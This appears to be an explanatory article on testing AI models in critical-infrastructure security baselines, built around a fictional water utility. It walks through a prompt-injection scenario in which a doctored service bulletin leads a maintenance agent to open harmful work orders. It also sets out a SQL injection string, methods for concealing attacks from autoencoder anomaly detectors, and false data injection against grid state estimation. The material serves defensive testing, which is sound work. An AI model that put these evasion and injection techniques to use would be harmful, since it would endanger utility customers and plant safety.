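# Testing AI models for attack in the security baselines of essential services

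## What is a security baseline, and where do essential services use AI?

An essential service is one whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health or the economy. The usual examples are electricity, drinking water, hospitals and payments. Laws also call these services critical infrastructure, and the United States divides them into 16 sectors. The operator is the organisation that runs the service and answers for its security. Operators buy much of what they run from suppliers, which build or host products or the models inside them. In late 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure that addressed cloud and computing providers, AI developers and infrastructure operators as separate layers of one supply chain, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure*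 (2024). Cloud providers and AI developers are both suppliers to the operator.

An operator's information technology (IT) handles email, billing and customer records. Its operational technology (OT), such as a pump controller or a chlorine sensor, monitors or controls physical processes. Governments and industry bodies set minimum security rules for both, but wrote them with conventional software in mind. Operators now also run forecasting models, language models and AI agents, and an attacker can sometimes mislead a model without breaking into any system. The question is what the rules should require for such attacks and how anyone would check compliance.

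### From written requirement to evidence

A security baseline is the minimum set of security measures that an authority expects of every organisation in a class. It may be voluntary or binding. Each measure is called a control and is worded so that an assessor can check whether the organisation has it in place. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines a baseline as a predefined set of controls, assembled for the protection needs of a group, which each organisation takes as its starting point.

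A good example for essential services is *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025), a list of 34 voluntary goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the arm of DHS responsible for critical infrastructure. CISA intends the list as "a floor—not a ceiling". In *CISA Releases Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 for Critical Infrastructure* (2025), WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, again encouraged its members to adopt the goals. To be listed, a practice had to reduce the risk from commonly observed threats, be clear and easy to define, and be practical for small organisations. Fixing the vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit in internet-facing systems met these criteria. "Implement zero trust", a design in which no user or device gets access by default, did not, because many small operators would struggle to carry it out.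 A rule on testing AI models would have to meet the same criteria.

Goal 3.A, on default passwords, shows how a control works. Manufacturers ship devices with factory passwords, which attackers use to get in and move through the network. CISA asks for an organisation-wide policy under which staff change the factory password on all hardware, software and firmware before connecting it to any network. The policy covers old and new password-protected equipment in both IT and OT. If a control system's password is fixed in its code, the operator should document a compensating measure and monitor the logs for traffic and login attempts. CISA rates the goal low in cost (under 5% of a year's security budget), high in impact and simple to implement, but says its ratings apply mainly to IT.

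One clause of IA-5, a longer control in NIST's catalogue, also requires organizations to change default authenticators, such as passwords and keys, before first use. *IA-05 Authenticator Management*, Open Security Architecture's public copy of the control, lists it in the low, moderate and high baselines.

An assessor at a water company would start with the written policy and the inventory of devices, and then check the devices themselves, largely with software. Tenable's *Authenticator Management*, a page from a maker of scanning tools, lists checks that correspond to the clause. One checks whether the configuration of a Cisco network device still has "public" or "private" as its "community string", a shared password for network monitoring. For the pump controller with the fixed password, the assessor asks for the documented exception and the login records. The evidence is then a policy,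 a result for each device and a short list of exceptions, from which two competent assessors should reach the same verdict. The thoroughness of assessments can vary. NIST's assessment procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive government information let the customer set the depth and coverage.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system within an agreed scope. It shows how far an attacker could get with a weakness that a scan finds, such as the factory password. The tester logs in with that password and tries to get from the device to the ones that run the pumps. Under goal 2.C, CISA asks operators to have outside experts test their defences regularly, with and without warning, and to deal with what the experts find. This goal is much harder to meet than the one on passwords, because CISA rates it as complex to implement and high in cost, which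 means over 15% of the security budget. An earlier edition of the goals, CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)*, was stricter and said that serious findings from one test should not turn up again in the next.

None of the 34 goals has a title about AI, and CISA plans to revise the list only every 24 to 36 months. The baseline still covers models in part, because they run on servers, behind accounts and networks, and the ordinary controls apply to all of these. CISA and the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) made this point in December 2025 in guidance on AI in OT, published with agencies from five other countries. They added that AI systems also face security risks of their own, such as prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions.

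### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and plain failure

DHS guidelines from April 2024 sort the risks that AI brings to critical infrastructure into three categories, which SecurityWeek lists as attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. A criminal who uses a language model to write convincing emails to a utility's staff is attacking with AI. Doctoring sensor readings so that the utility's own model overlooks a fault is an attack on an AI system, the category that attack testing of models covers. If the model overlooks the fault because nobody retrained it after the utility replaced its pumps, that is a failure in design or implementation.

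*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with government, industry and five infrastructure sectors. It found that organisations were often unsure how to apply NIST's AI risk framework alongside its cybersecurity framework. The joint guidance of 2025 is mostly about failure rather than attack. CISA and ASD's ACSC list ten risks in their overview, and only one is chiefly about attack. The others, such as poor data, models that grow less accurate as conditions change, and staff who rely on models too much, can arise without an attacker, but they can also make an attack easier. For example, if control room staff have learned to ignore a detector after months of false alarms, an attacker has less need to evade it.

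### Where the models sit

CISA and ASD's ACSC use the Purdue model to show where AI appears in an operator's systems. This standard model divides an industrial network into levels, with the machinery at the bottom and the offices at the top.

| Purdue level | What is there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Mainly a source of data for training predictive models |
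| 1: local controllers | Small computers that run one piece of equipment | Lightweight predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room systems and screens for one process | Predictive models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a store of past readings | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
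| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise IT | Language models and AI agents in business processes; joint analysis of IT and OT data |

Predictive models, which forecast a quantity or flag a pattern, are thus typical of levels 0 to 3. Language models are typical of levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data the operator has exported from the plant. The table mixes established uses with potential ones, so it does not show how common the uses are.

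There is little evidence on where essential services use AI. In 2024, Crichton and colleagues reviewed federal reports and sector literature. They found that organisations had used AI to scan security logs since the 1990s and that predictive systems had a long history in infrastructure, but they found no explicit example of generative AI in operational technology (OT). For water, their sources contained no current or near-term example in either general IT or OT. I would not read much into that gap in 2026, because the federal sources on water were old and short on detail, and the researchers also mention water facilities among the places where AI detects intrusions. An operator may also acquire a model without intending to. CISA and ASD's ACSC describe OT suppliers that build AI into their devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work.

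### A water utility with three models

Eastmere Water is a fictional utility that supplies 200,000 people from two treatment works and 30 pumping stations. It runs three AI models, none of which controls equipment directly.

The demand forecaster, which runs at level 3, predicts how much water customers will use in each hour of the next two days. Eastmere's engineers trained it on five years of meter and flow readings, and it also uses a weather forecast from an outside company. Staff use its predictions to decide when to pump and how full to keep the reservoirs.

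The anomaly detector, at level 2, monitors pump vibration, motor current, pressure and chlorine readings, and raises an alarm in the control room when the pattern is abnormal. It came as part of the control-room software, whose supplier updates the detector remotely.

The maintenance assistant is a language model that a software company hosts in the cloud for Eastmere's business network, at level 4. It reads manuals and service bulletins from equipment suppliers, answers technicians' questions, and opens work orders in the maintenance system. Because it can open work orders, it is an AI agent, which is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through software tools.

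### The attack surface of a deployed model

An attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can influence a system or take something from it. A deployed model's attack surface has six parts.

| Part | At Eastmere Water | Who could reach it | Attack classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Five years of meter and flow readings | Anyone able to alter the stored records or the meters | Poisoning |
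| Parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) | The detector's model file | Anyone able to write to the server that holds the file or its updates | Poisoning, theft |
| Inputs | Sensor readings, the weather forecast, supplier documents | Anyone able to change a reading or send a document | Evasion, prompt injection |
| Outputs | Forecasts, alarms, answers to technicians | Anyone able to query the model or read its logs | Model extraction |
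| Connected tools | The assistant's account in the maintenance system | Anyone able to steer the assistant, or to steal the account | Indirect prompt injection |
| Supplier's service | The cloud host, the remote update connection | The supplier's staff, and anyone who breaks into the supplier | Supply-chain compromise, denial of service |

Security baselines already cover much of this, since an operator can lock, log and back up records, model files and accounts. Inputs are harder to secure because the models exist to take in material from outside. An attacker can send Eastmere a service bulletin without breaking into any system, and a check for default passwords would not detect it.

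Training data also needs protection because it could help an intruder. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that if an operator gathers its operational data in one place, an intruder who gets in could use it to plan a more precise attack on the plant. Short-lived measurements such as pressures and flow rates may also persist in the model in statistical form after training, so a copy of Eastmere's forecaster could reveal something about how Eastmere's network behaves.

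Eastmere can see least of the supplier's part of the attack surface. It learns what data the detector sends out and when the model changes only if the contract requires the control-room supplier to tell it. The two agencies advise operators to settle these points in the contract, along with where the models are hosted and whether the operator can switch off the AI features.

### What each model could do if subverted

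If an attacker pushes Eastmere's demand forecast too low before a hot weekend, the reservoirs will be short of water when demand peaks. Pressure then falls, homes on high ground lose their supply, hydrants weaken, and dirty groundwater can enter the pipes through leaks. A forecast that is too high does less damage, but it wastes electricity and leaves water standing in the reservoirs while its disinfectant decays. Both effects take hours to build and show on the reservoir gauges, so attentive operators have time to intervene.

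Silencing the anomaly detector causes harm only if something else goes wrong, such as a bearing failing or an intruder elsewhere in the network changing the chlorine dose. The problem then continues undetected until a pump breaks or customers drink badly treated water. An attacker could also set off false alarms until staff shut down healthy pumps or stop paying attention. CISA and ASD's ACSC list needless downtime and distracted operators among the risks of faulty alarms, even when nobody causes the alarms on purpose.

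The maintenance assistant is the furthest of the three from the pumps, but it is probably the easiest for an attacker to reach because it reads text written by outsiders. A doctored bulletin could lead it to open a work order for a technician to isolate a healthy pump or recalibrate a chlorine sensor to the wrong value. It might also reveal network diagrams and equipment lists, which CISA and ASD's ACSC class as data of lasting value to attackers. The agencies hold that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in OT, and Eastmere's assistant formally makes none. But if a technician carries out a plausible work order from the assistant, text at level 4 leads to a change at level 0 without passing through a firewall.

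## How does testing an AI model differ from testing conventional software?

Suppose Eastmere Water hires a security firm to test its maintenance system, where technicians and the maintenance assistant open work orders. The form technicians use to search old orders has an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and anyone who types a fragment of it into the form can read or change records they shouldn't have access to. In a conventional assessment, the testers list the systems, scan them for known flaws and exploit what they find. Eastmere then patches the flaws, and the testers try again. The firm can take the same steps with the assistant and the anomaly detector, but the results mean something different.

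### The five steps, applied to a model

The inventory entry for the maintenance system needs little more than a product name and a version number. The entry for the assistant also needs the underlying language model, the supplier's standing instructions to that model, the documents it reads and the tools it can use, because a change in any of these can change the assistant's behaviour. If the supplier swaps the hosted model, the entry on Eastmere's list may stay the same even though the firm would now be testing a different system. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on red teams (testers who play the attacker), recommends that testers also estimate at this stage how much each AI component matters to the organisation and how likely an attacker is to exploit it.

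A scanner compares version numbers with public lists of known flaws. If the flaw in the search form is on a list, the scanner finds it within minutes. Most model weaknesses are on no such list, and AI companies do not reliably report them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. The nearest substitute for a scan is software that runs a collection of known attacks against the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team built an open-source tool, PyRIT, to automate part of its testing because its products had become too many and too varied to test entirely by hand. But a clean result is weaker evidence for a model than for software. A server that runs the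 corrected version no longer has the flaw, whereas a model that resists 500 known injection texts may still follow a reworded version of one of them.

At the exploit step, the testers need to know what counts as a failure. Under the maintenance system's specification, a search for the North works should return only orders for the North works. Nobody wrote such a rule for the anomaly detector, which learned the line between normal and abnormal readings from data. Eastmere and the testers therefore have to agree on a definition of failure first, such as no alarm within ten minutes of a bearing overheating. Models also fail in ways that people do not foresee, and it is often hard to find out why, as Sinha and colleagues point out. Common software flaws, by contrast, tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a programmer forgetting to check an input.

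The search form fails every time the tester types the same fragment, so one demonstration proves the flaw. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the assistant may ignore a doctored service bulletin nine times and act on it the tenth. The finding is therefore a failure rate. If an attack works in 5% of independent attempts, a single trial misses it 95% of the time, and even 60 trials miss it about 5% of the time. The detector normally gives the same output for the same readings because its parameters are fixed. But its readings vary from hour to hour, so the useful finding is again a rate, the share of realistic conditions in which the attack works.

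Penetration testers usually define success as gaining unauthorized access. An attack on the assistant may not need such access, because anyone can send Eastmere a bulletin. The goal of the test therefore has to be an effect, such as a work order to isolate a healthy pump.

A developer can patch the search form by rewriting a few lines, but the detector has no faulty line to rewrite. Its supplier can retrain it on the doctored vibration pattern it missed. Retraining changes many parameters at once, though, so the new detector may catch that pattern but miss a slightly different one, or raise false alarms on healthy pumps. Sinha and colleagues say that researchers have studied doctored inputs to image classifiers for over a decade but made little progress on making the classifiers robust. They add that conventional security also has a few unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses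 in modern processors. For such flaws, the industry blocks individual exploits where it can, makes attacks harder and adds other layers of defence.

To retest the search form, the firm repeats the original exploit and checks that it fails. With a model, the testers also have to try new variants of the attack, check that the model still does its normal job, and test again when the model changes.

### Why prompt injection is unlike SQL injection

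The doctored bulletin is a prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C considers it dangerous to compare the two attacks. Security staff already know SQL injection and often assume that prompt injection works the same way. David C's argument is based on how a database and a language model treat the text they receive.

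To find the orders for one site, a carelessly written program pastes the technician's entry into the middle of a command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE site = 'North'`

If an attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead of North, the first quotation mark closes the text early and the database takes the rest as part of the command:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE site = '' OR '1'='1'`

One always equals one, so the database returns every order. To prevent this, the program can use a parameterised query. It sends the command with a placeholder, `SELECT * FROM orders WHERE site = ?`, and sends the technician's entry separately. The entry cannot alter the command, so the database looks for a site whose name is literally `' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This protection covers every possible entry, and a reviewer can confirm it by reading the code.

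A language model has no equivalent of the placeholder. The supplier's instructions, the technician's question and the bulletin all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Suppliers can mark the bulletin as data, train the model to prioritise their instructions, or try to detect injections. David C accepts that such measures can make attacks harder, but says they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the attack endlessly.

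David C would instead treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using privileges they lack on their behalf. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but in this view they can only make an attack on a language model less likely and limit the damage, mainly through conventional safeguards outside the model. One simple rule is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose material it is processing. Under this rule, Eastmere's assistant could not open work orders while processing an outsider's bulletin. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

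Testers can measure how often the assistant follows a doctored bulletin. They can also check whether the maintenance system rejects any isolation order from the assistant's account that an engineer hasn't approved, which has a yes-or-no answer. To find out, a tester can log in to that account and submit an unapproved order, without involving the model. This safeguard probably protects Eastmere better than an assistant that scores well, because it still works when an injection succeeds.

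David C bases the argument on how current language models work and claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever fully solve the problem. The argument also does not apply to every model. Eastmere's detector receives numbers and follows no instructions, so an attacker has to exploit the boundary it learned between normal and abnormal readings.

### CISA's case for the existing method

CISA had taken a different position a year earlier, in November 2024. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa argued that AI red teaming belongs within software testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the process for checking that software is reliable and fit for its purpose. Engineers have used TEVV for more than four decades, and a separate process for AI would take organisations time and money.

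Spring and Bawa's main argument is that the supposed peculiarities of AI have precedents in ordinary software. In 1986, flaws in the software of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce and hard to trace to particular lines of code. Testing for robustness is not new either, since braking software has to cope with slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Ordinary software can also be extremely sensitive to small changes in input. In 2021, a flaw in the web server NGINX could give an attacker control of the machine through a change to one or a few bytes from the network. Spring and Bawa concede that AI calls for some adaptation, but not enough to justify a drastically different approach.

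These precedents show that unpredictable and hard-to-explain failures are not unique to AI. The comparison is weaker for repair, because engineers who find a race condition can remove it. Spring and Bawa also cite Rice's theorem, according to which no general method can decide whether any given program has a particular non-trivial property. But the theorem does not rule out proofs about a specific program. A parameterised query provides such a guarantee with little effort, while nobody can currently offer the same guarantee for Eastmere's assistant.

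CISA's position and the NCSC argument are compatible because Spring and Bawa are mostly concerned with how to organise testing, and David C with what a defence can achieve. Sinha and colleagues likewise want to treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, which has already adapted to cloud services and internet-connected devices. In their review, none of the 69 papers about cyber red teams mentioned an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 about AI red teams covered scanning, vulnerability analysis or the pre-engagement stage, in which testers and client agree on scope and rules. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what commercial testers do, but these suggest that each group lacks skills that the other has.

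Most of the conventional method carries over. Testers still need authorisation, an agreed scope and a realistic attacker, and they still need to record what they did and how the operator responded. TechTarget's *What to know about red team testing and the law* reports that lawyers on a 2026 conference panel expected regulators to ask for this record. The inventory and the scan also carry over, with additions. With an AI model, however, testers cannot assume that a flaw is gone once an exploit stops working.

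Disclosure practices also need some changes for AI models. Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it secret until the supplier has a patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which reports on an expert workshop, records doubts about whether this can work for weaknesses that nobody can patch. One weakness may also affect models from several providers, as *FLARE-AI* (2026) points out, so a researcher may have to coordinate with all of them.

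### How well CVE and CVSS fit

The scan in a conventional assessment depends on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw an identifier. For years, the catalogue contained almost nothing on machine learning. As of September 2022, *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* reported only one known entry for a vulnerability in a machine learning model, Proofpoint's email filter, which an attacker could copy through queries to get spam past the original. Common Weakness Enumeration, a companion catalogue of weakness types, now has an entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. A public copy of that entry lists 29 CVE records.

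Some of these records work just like those for other software. One, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, describes a flaw in the development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions, so a scanner can find them and an operator can tell which update to install.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid granting or refusing a CVE identifier solely because a product uses AI. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, and it can receive an identifier before a fix exists. Suppliers often decide whether vulnerabilities in their own products get identifiers. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and other model behaviour from its policy,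 and generally assigns no identifiers to flaws on its own servers. Customers have nothing to install when a server flaw is fixed, but they may never hear of the flaw.

For Eastmere, the rules would probably work out as follows.

| Weakness | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection in the maintenance system | Yes | An ordinary flaw in a product on the market |
| Unsafe loading of the detector's model file | Yes | The flaw is in the software that loads the file |
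| Prompt injection in the hosted assistant | Uncertain | GitLab's flaw has one, but a supplier may not assign any to hosted services |
| Doctored readings that the detector misses | Usually no | Evading detection does not count unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern |
| A detector that someone secretly altered before delivery | Possibly | The rules allow identifiers for products that someone has made malicious |
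| Any weakness in Eastmere's own demand forecaster | No | The forecaster was never publicly available |

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for leaving most model weaknesses out of the CVE catalogue, because a model under an evasion attack computes its output as usual and an identifier would only restate that models in general are open to such attacks. NVIDIA makes a possible exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor, because users can identify the affected file. The company publishes models and so has an interest in the answer, but a CVE programme working group also told the CVE Board (2025) that most issues arise in applications of models rather than in the models. Leaving these weaknesses out is reasonable for a catalogue of fixable flaws, but it means that a clean CVE scan of the detector gives Eastmere almost no information about evasion.

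The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches it, how complex the attack is and how much damage it does. Its basic measures don't include how often an attack succeeds. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) found that version 3.1 had no direct way to represent agents caught in loops or floods of prompts that run up costs, so quite different attacks received similar exploitability values. The paper describes version 4.0 as better suited to LLM-based systems.

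CVSS 4.0 can still give very different flaws the same score. Two prompt injection records in Common Weakness Enumeration both score 5.3, or medium. The flaw in OpsTree REMS reveals an assistant's hidden instructions, while the DeepSeek-Reasonix record links to a write-up on using the flaw to run commands. Version 3.1 separated them more clearly, at 4.3 and 6.3, but different organisations did the scoring, and two records are too few to support a general conclusion.

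OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, is building a separate scoring system for AI agents, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). Microsoft has its own severity classes, including one for attacks that manipulate a model's response to a single request without changing the model. Until one scale becomes standard, Eastmere should record the attack's success rate and the worst thing the model could do at the plant alongside any score. Even for ordinary software, a CVE record confirms that a flaw exists but not that it should be fixed first, as a speaker from Tenable told a CVE Program forum (CVE Program, 2026).

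### Ordinary flaws around the model

Models run inside conventional software, which still needs conventional tests. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 GitHub security advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. They found no new class of coding weakness. Code injection was the most common with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialisation with 22 each. Deserialisation turns a stored file back into working objects in memory, and if a program does this carelessly, code hidden in the file can run. The advisories included such a flaw in vLLM, a program that serves language models. SQL injection, which David C describes as rare on websites today, appeared 11 times.

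The researchers also read 100 of the advisories and sorted them by a widely used list of ten risks for language-model applications. Supply-chain risks appeared in 44%, excessive agency (too much autonomy or too many permissions) in 20% and prompt injection in 18%. In one case, an attacker could run code through prompt templates in the spacy-llm package. The advisory correctly recorded code injection but had no field to show that the attack came through the prompt. An operator who relied on that label would install the patch but might never check what other outside text reaches the model.

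GitHub's database collects flaws in software packages, so it would contain few weaknesses of the models themselves. The study therefore cannot show that such weaknesses are rare, but it shows that AI products contain many flaws that ordinary tests can find. At Eastmere, an attacker who can change the maintenance database through the search form can add a false work order without using the assistant.

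## Which attacks on forecasting and detection models should be tested?

An attacker can mislead Eastmere's demand forecaster or anomaly detector only by changing the readings, the training records or the model itself. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) gives these attacks standard names and sorts them by the attacker's goals, knowledge and access. It does not set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on how an organisation uses the model. The operator therefore has to decide which attacks are worth testing.

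### The classes of attack

NIST (2025) distinguishes three attacker goals. An integrity attack makes the model produce an output that suits the attacker, an availability attack makes the model useless to everyone, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between, such as someone who buys the same control-room software as Eastmere and studies the detector in it. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical and recommends white-box analysis to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

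| Class | Attacker's goal | Access | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | A wrong output for a particular input | The model's inputs during use | None to full |
| Poisoning | Worse performance overall, or errors in chosen cases | Some training data, the model's parameters or the training code | Little for crude attacks, more for precise ones |
| Backdoor | An error whenever a secret trigger appears in the input | Usually training data and later inputs; sometimes the training code or the model | Depends on how the attacker plants it |
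| Model extraction | A working copy of the model, or details of its design | Queries to the model | Little at the start |
| Inference about training data | Whether a record was in the data, or what the data contain | Usually queries | None to full |

NIST treats a backdoor as a form of poisoning, but it is worth listing separately because ordinary accuracy checks can miss it. For example, a backdoored detector could work normally until the pressure readings at one station followed a certain pattern, and then ignore a failing bearing.

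### Evasion when the inputs come from a plant

Let x be the model's current inputs, f the model and d the change that the attacker makes. Evasion is then a search problem:

find d in S such that f(x + d) is the output the attacker wants.

S is the set of changes d that the attacker can make to the input x. If the detector would raise an alarm on x, the attacker looks for a d in S that prevents the alarm. A forecaster has no alarm threshold, so the attacker looks for the d in S that pushes the forecast as far as possible up or down.

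In research on image classifiers, S is often the set of changes too small for a person to notice, and the attacker may alter every pixel. In a plant, S depends first on which sensors the attacker controls. Suppose the detector reads 40 sensors and an intruder has taken over a controller connected to four of them. Then d must be zero for the other 36, but the four changes may be large. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes what attackers can read from what they can write. An intruder with a wiretap may see every reading in the plant but be able to falsify only those from one substation.

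Physical laws further narrow the choice of attacks to test. Suppose one of Eastmere's reservoirs has a surface of 400 square metres, and 60 cubic metres of water flow in every hour while 100 flow out. The level must then fall by 10 centimetres an hour. An attacker can try to hide this by freezing the level reading, but it will no longer match the two flow readings. The attacker then has to falsify a flow reading too, which may not match a pump's motor current. An attacker can still send impossible values, but a detector that has learned how the readings move together is likely to flag them.

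Erba and colleagues also require the attacker to compute each false reading before the next one is due, and to set on/off values only to on or off. A test that adds a little random noise to all 40 sensors therefore provides little evidence about Eastmere's risk, because its S describes a different attacker. NIST reports the same problem in network security, where attack methods borrowed from work on images produced inputs that could not occur.

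### False data in a power grid

Attackers can sometimes satisfy the physics exactly. A grid's control centre cannot measure everything directly, so it runs state estimation, a calculation that infers the condition of the grid from meter readings. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to corrupt the result without failing its error check. They used a common linear approximation:

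z = Hx + e

In this equation, z is the list of meter readings and x is the list of unknowns, here the voltage angles at the substations, which determine how power flows. H is a table of fixed numbers set by the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, and e is measurement error. The control centre computes x̂, the estimate of x that best fits the readings. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the real readings and those x̂ implies. A residual above a set size indicates bad data.

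The attacker chooses an error c to put into the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The best fit to the new readings is x̂ + c, so the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the same residual as before. If the true readings passed the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

Suppose three substations are joined in a triangle. One is the reference, with an angle of 0, and the others have angles of 10 and 6. In suitable units, the flow on each line is the difference between the angles at its ends, so the three line meters read 10, 6 and 4. If an attacker raises only the first reading, to 13, no pair of angles fits all three readings. The best fit is 12 and 7, which leaves each reading off by 1 and may trigger the check. If the attacker also raises the third reading from 4 to 7, angles of 13 and 6 fit perfectly and the residual is zero.

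Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test grids. When the attacker could choose which meters to compromise, four were enough to cause some undetected error in every grid, including the largest, which has 1,122 meters. Putting a specific error into one chosen quantity in that grid usually took ten meters. Attackers who could not choose their meters needed many more. With a random 30% of the meters, they could construct an attack about 60% of the time in the largest grid and about 10% of the time in one with 490 meters. Both kinds of attacker also had to know H, which power companies usually keep secret, and change the readings before the control centre used them.

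Securing some of the meters can prevent undetectable attacks. Such an attack has to leave every secured meter unchanged, and if those meters alone determine x, the only c that does this is zero. In the triangle, securing any two of the three meters blocks the attack.

False data injection exploits the published equations of state estimation, which is a conventional calculation. Neither the attack nor the calculation involves machine learning, so a baseline could include a test for false data injection even for grid operators that use no AI.

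### What a learned detector adds

The detectors that Erba and colleagues attacked each use a neural network, in the main case an autoencoder, instead of H. The network learns from normal operation to reproduce the plant's readings, so it reproduces normal readings well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its reconstruction error serves as the residual. The detector raises an alarm when the average squared error over a short period exceeds a threshold. In the original design, 99.5% of the errors on the training data fall below that threshold.

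A detector trained on a plant's normal traffic can learn patterns that the plant's equations don't capture, such as when pumps usually run. It could therefore flag false readings that are physically consistent but unusual for the plant. However, an attacker no longer needs the equations either, and can train a neural network to imitate the same patterns after recording enough normal traffic.

Erba and colleagues tested this on two water distribution systems. One was a simulated network with 43 sensors. The other was WADI, a physical testbed in Singapore, from which they used 82 sensors. The data for both contained attacks on the physical process, and the experiment was to hide them by falsifying readings. The researchers compared three methods:

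- Replay sends the control room readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day.
- White-box search uses a copy of the detector to find the reading with the largest error, tries other normal values for it, and repeats until the alarm would stop.
- The black-box method passes the abnormal readings through the attacker's own autoencoder, which makes them look normal. It needs recorded traffic but no access to the detector.

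The table gives the detector's recall, which is the share of time steps under attack that it flagged. A lower figure means better concealment.

| Sensors under the attacker's control | Method | Simulated network | WADI testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.31 |
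| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | White-box search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Those of one controller | Black-box autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Replay evades detection almost perfectly when the attacker controls every sensor. With fewer sensors, it can make the attack easier to detect because the replayed readings disagree with the live ones. When the researchers replayed selected groups of sensors in the simulated network, recall rose above its original level unless the group included at least 40 of the 43 sensors. However, replaying the sensors of one controller lowered recall, so the choice of sensors matters as well as the number.

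In the testbed results, how robust the detector appears depends heavily on the attack used to test it. A tester who tried only replay from one controller would have seen recall fall only from 0.68 to 0.64, and might have passed the detector. White-box search from the same controller cut recall to 0.12. A black-box attacker who controlled all the sensors cut it to 0.24 with only 16 hours of recorded traffic.

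In a live trial on WADI, Erba and colleagues repeated five of the physical attacks. The detector caught four when the researchers did not try to conceal them, and none when they used white-box search or the black-box autoencoder. Five attacks are a small sample, and the simulated attacker controlled all the sensors. The trial does show that the autoencoder is fast enough for live use, since it needed about five milliseconds per set of readings and new readings arrived every ten seconds.

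An operator needs to know whether a detector will raise an alarm in time, which recall per time step does not directly measure. A detector with a recall of 0.12 still flags some of the time steps under attack, and one alarm may be enough if the control room is alert. If Eastmere defines failure as no alarm within ten minutes, its results could look better or worse than those in the table. The detectors are also several years old, and even without concealment they missed a third or more of the time steps under attack. So although the experiments are a good model for a test, their results are a poor prediction of how Eastmere's detector would score.

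### What a few degrees do to a forecast

An attacker can reach the forecaster more easily, because one of its inputs comes from an outside weather company. Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) studied this route in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*. They trained three kinds of neural network to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand from past demand, the weather and the calendar. The attacker could change only the temperatures, each by at most 4°F (about 2.2°C), and did not know the models' parameters.

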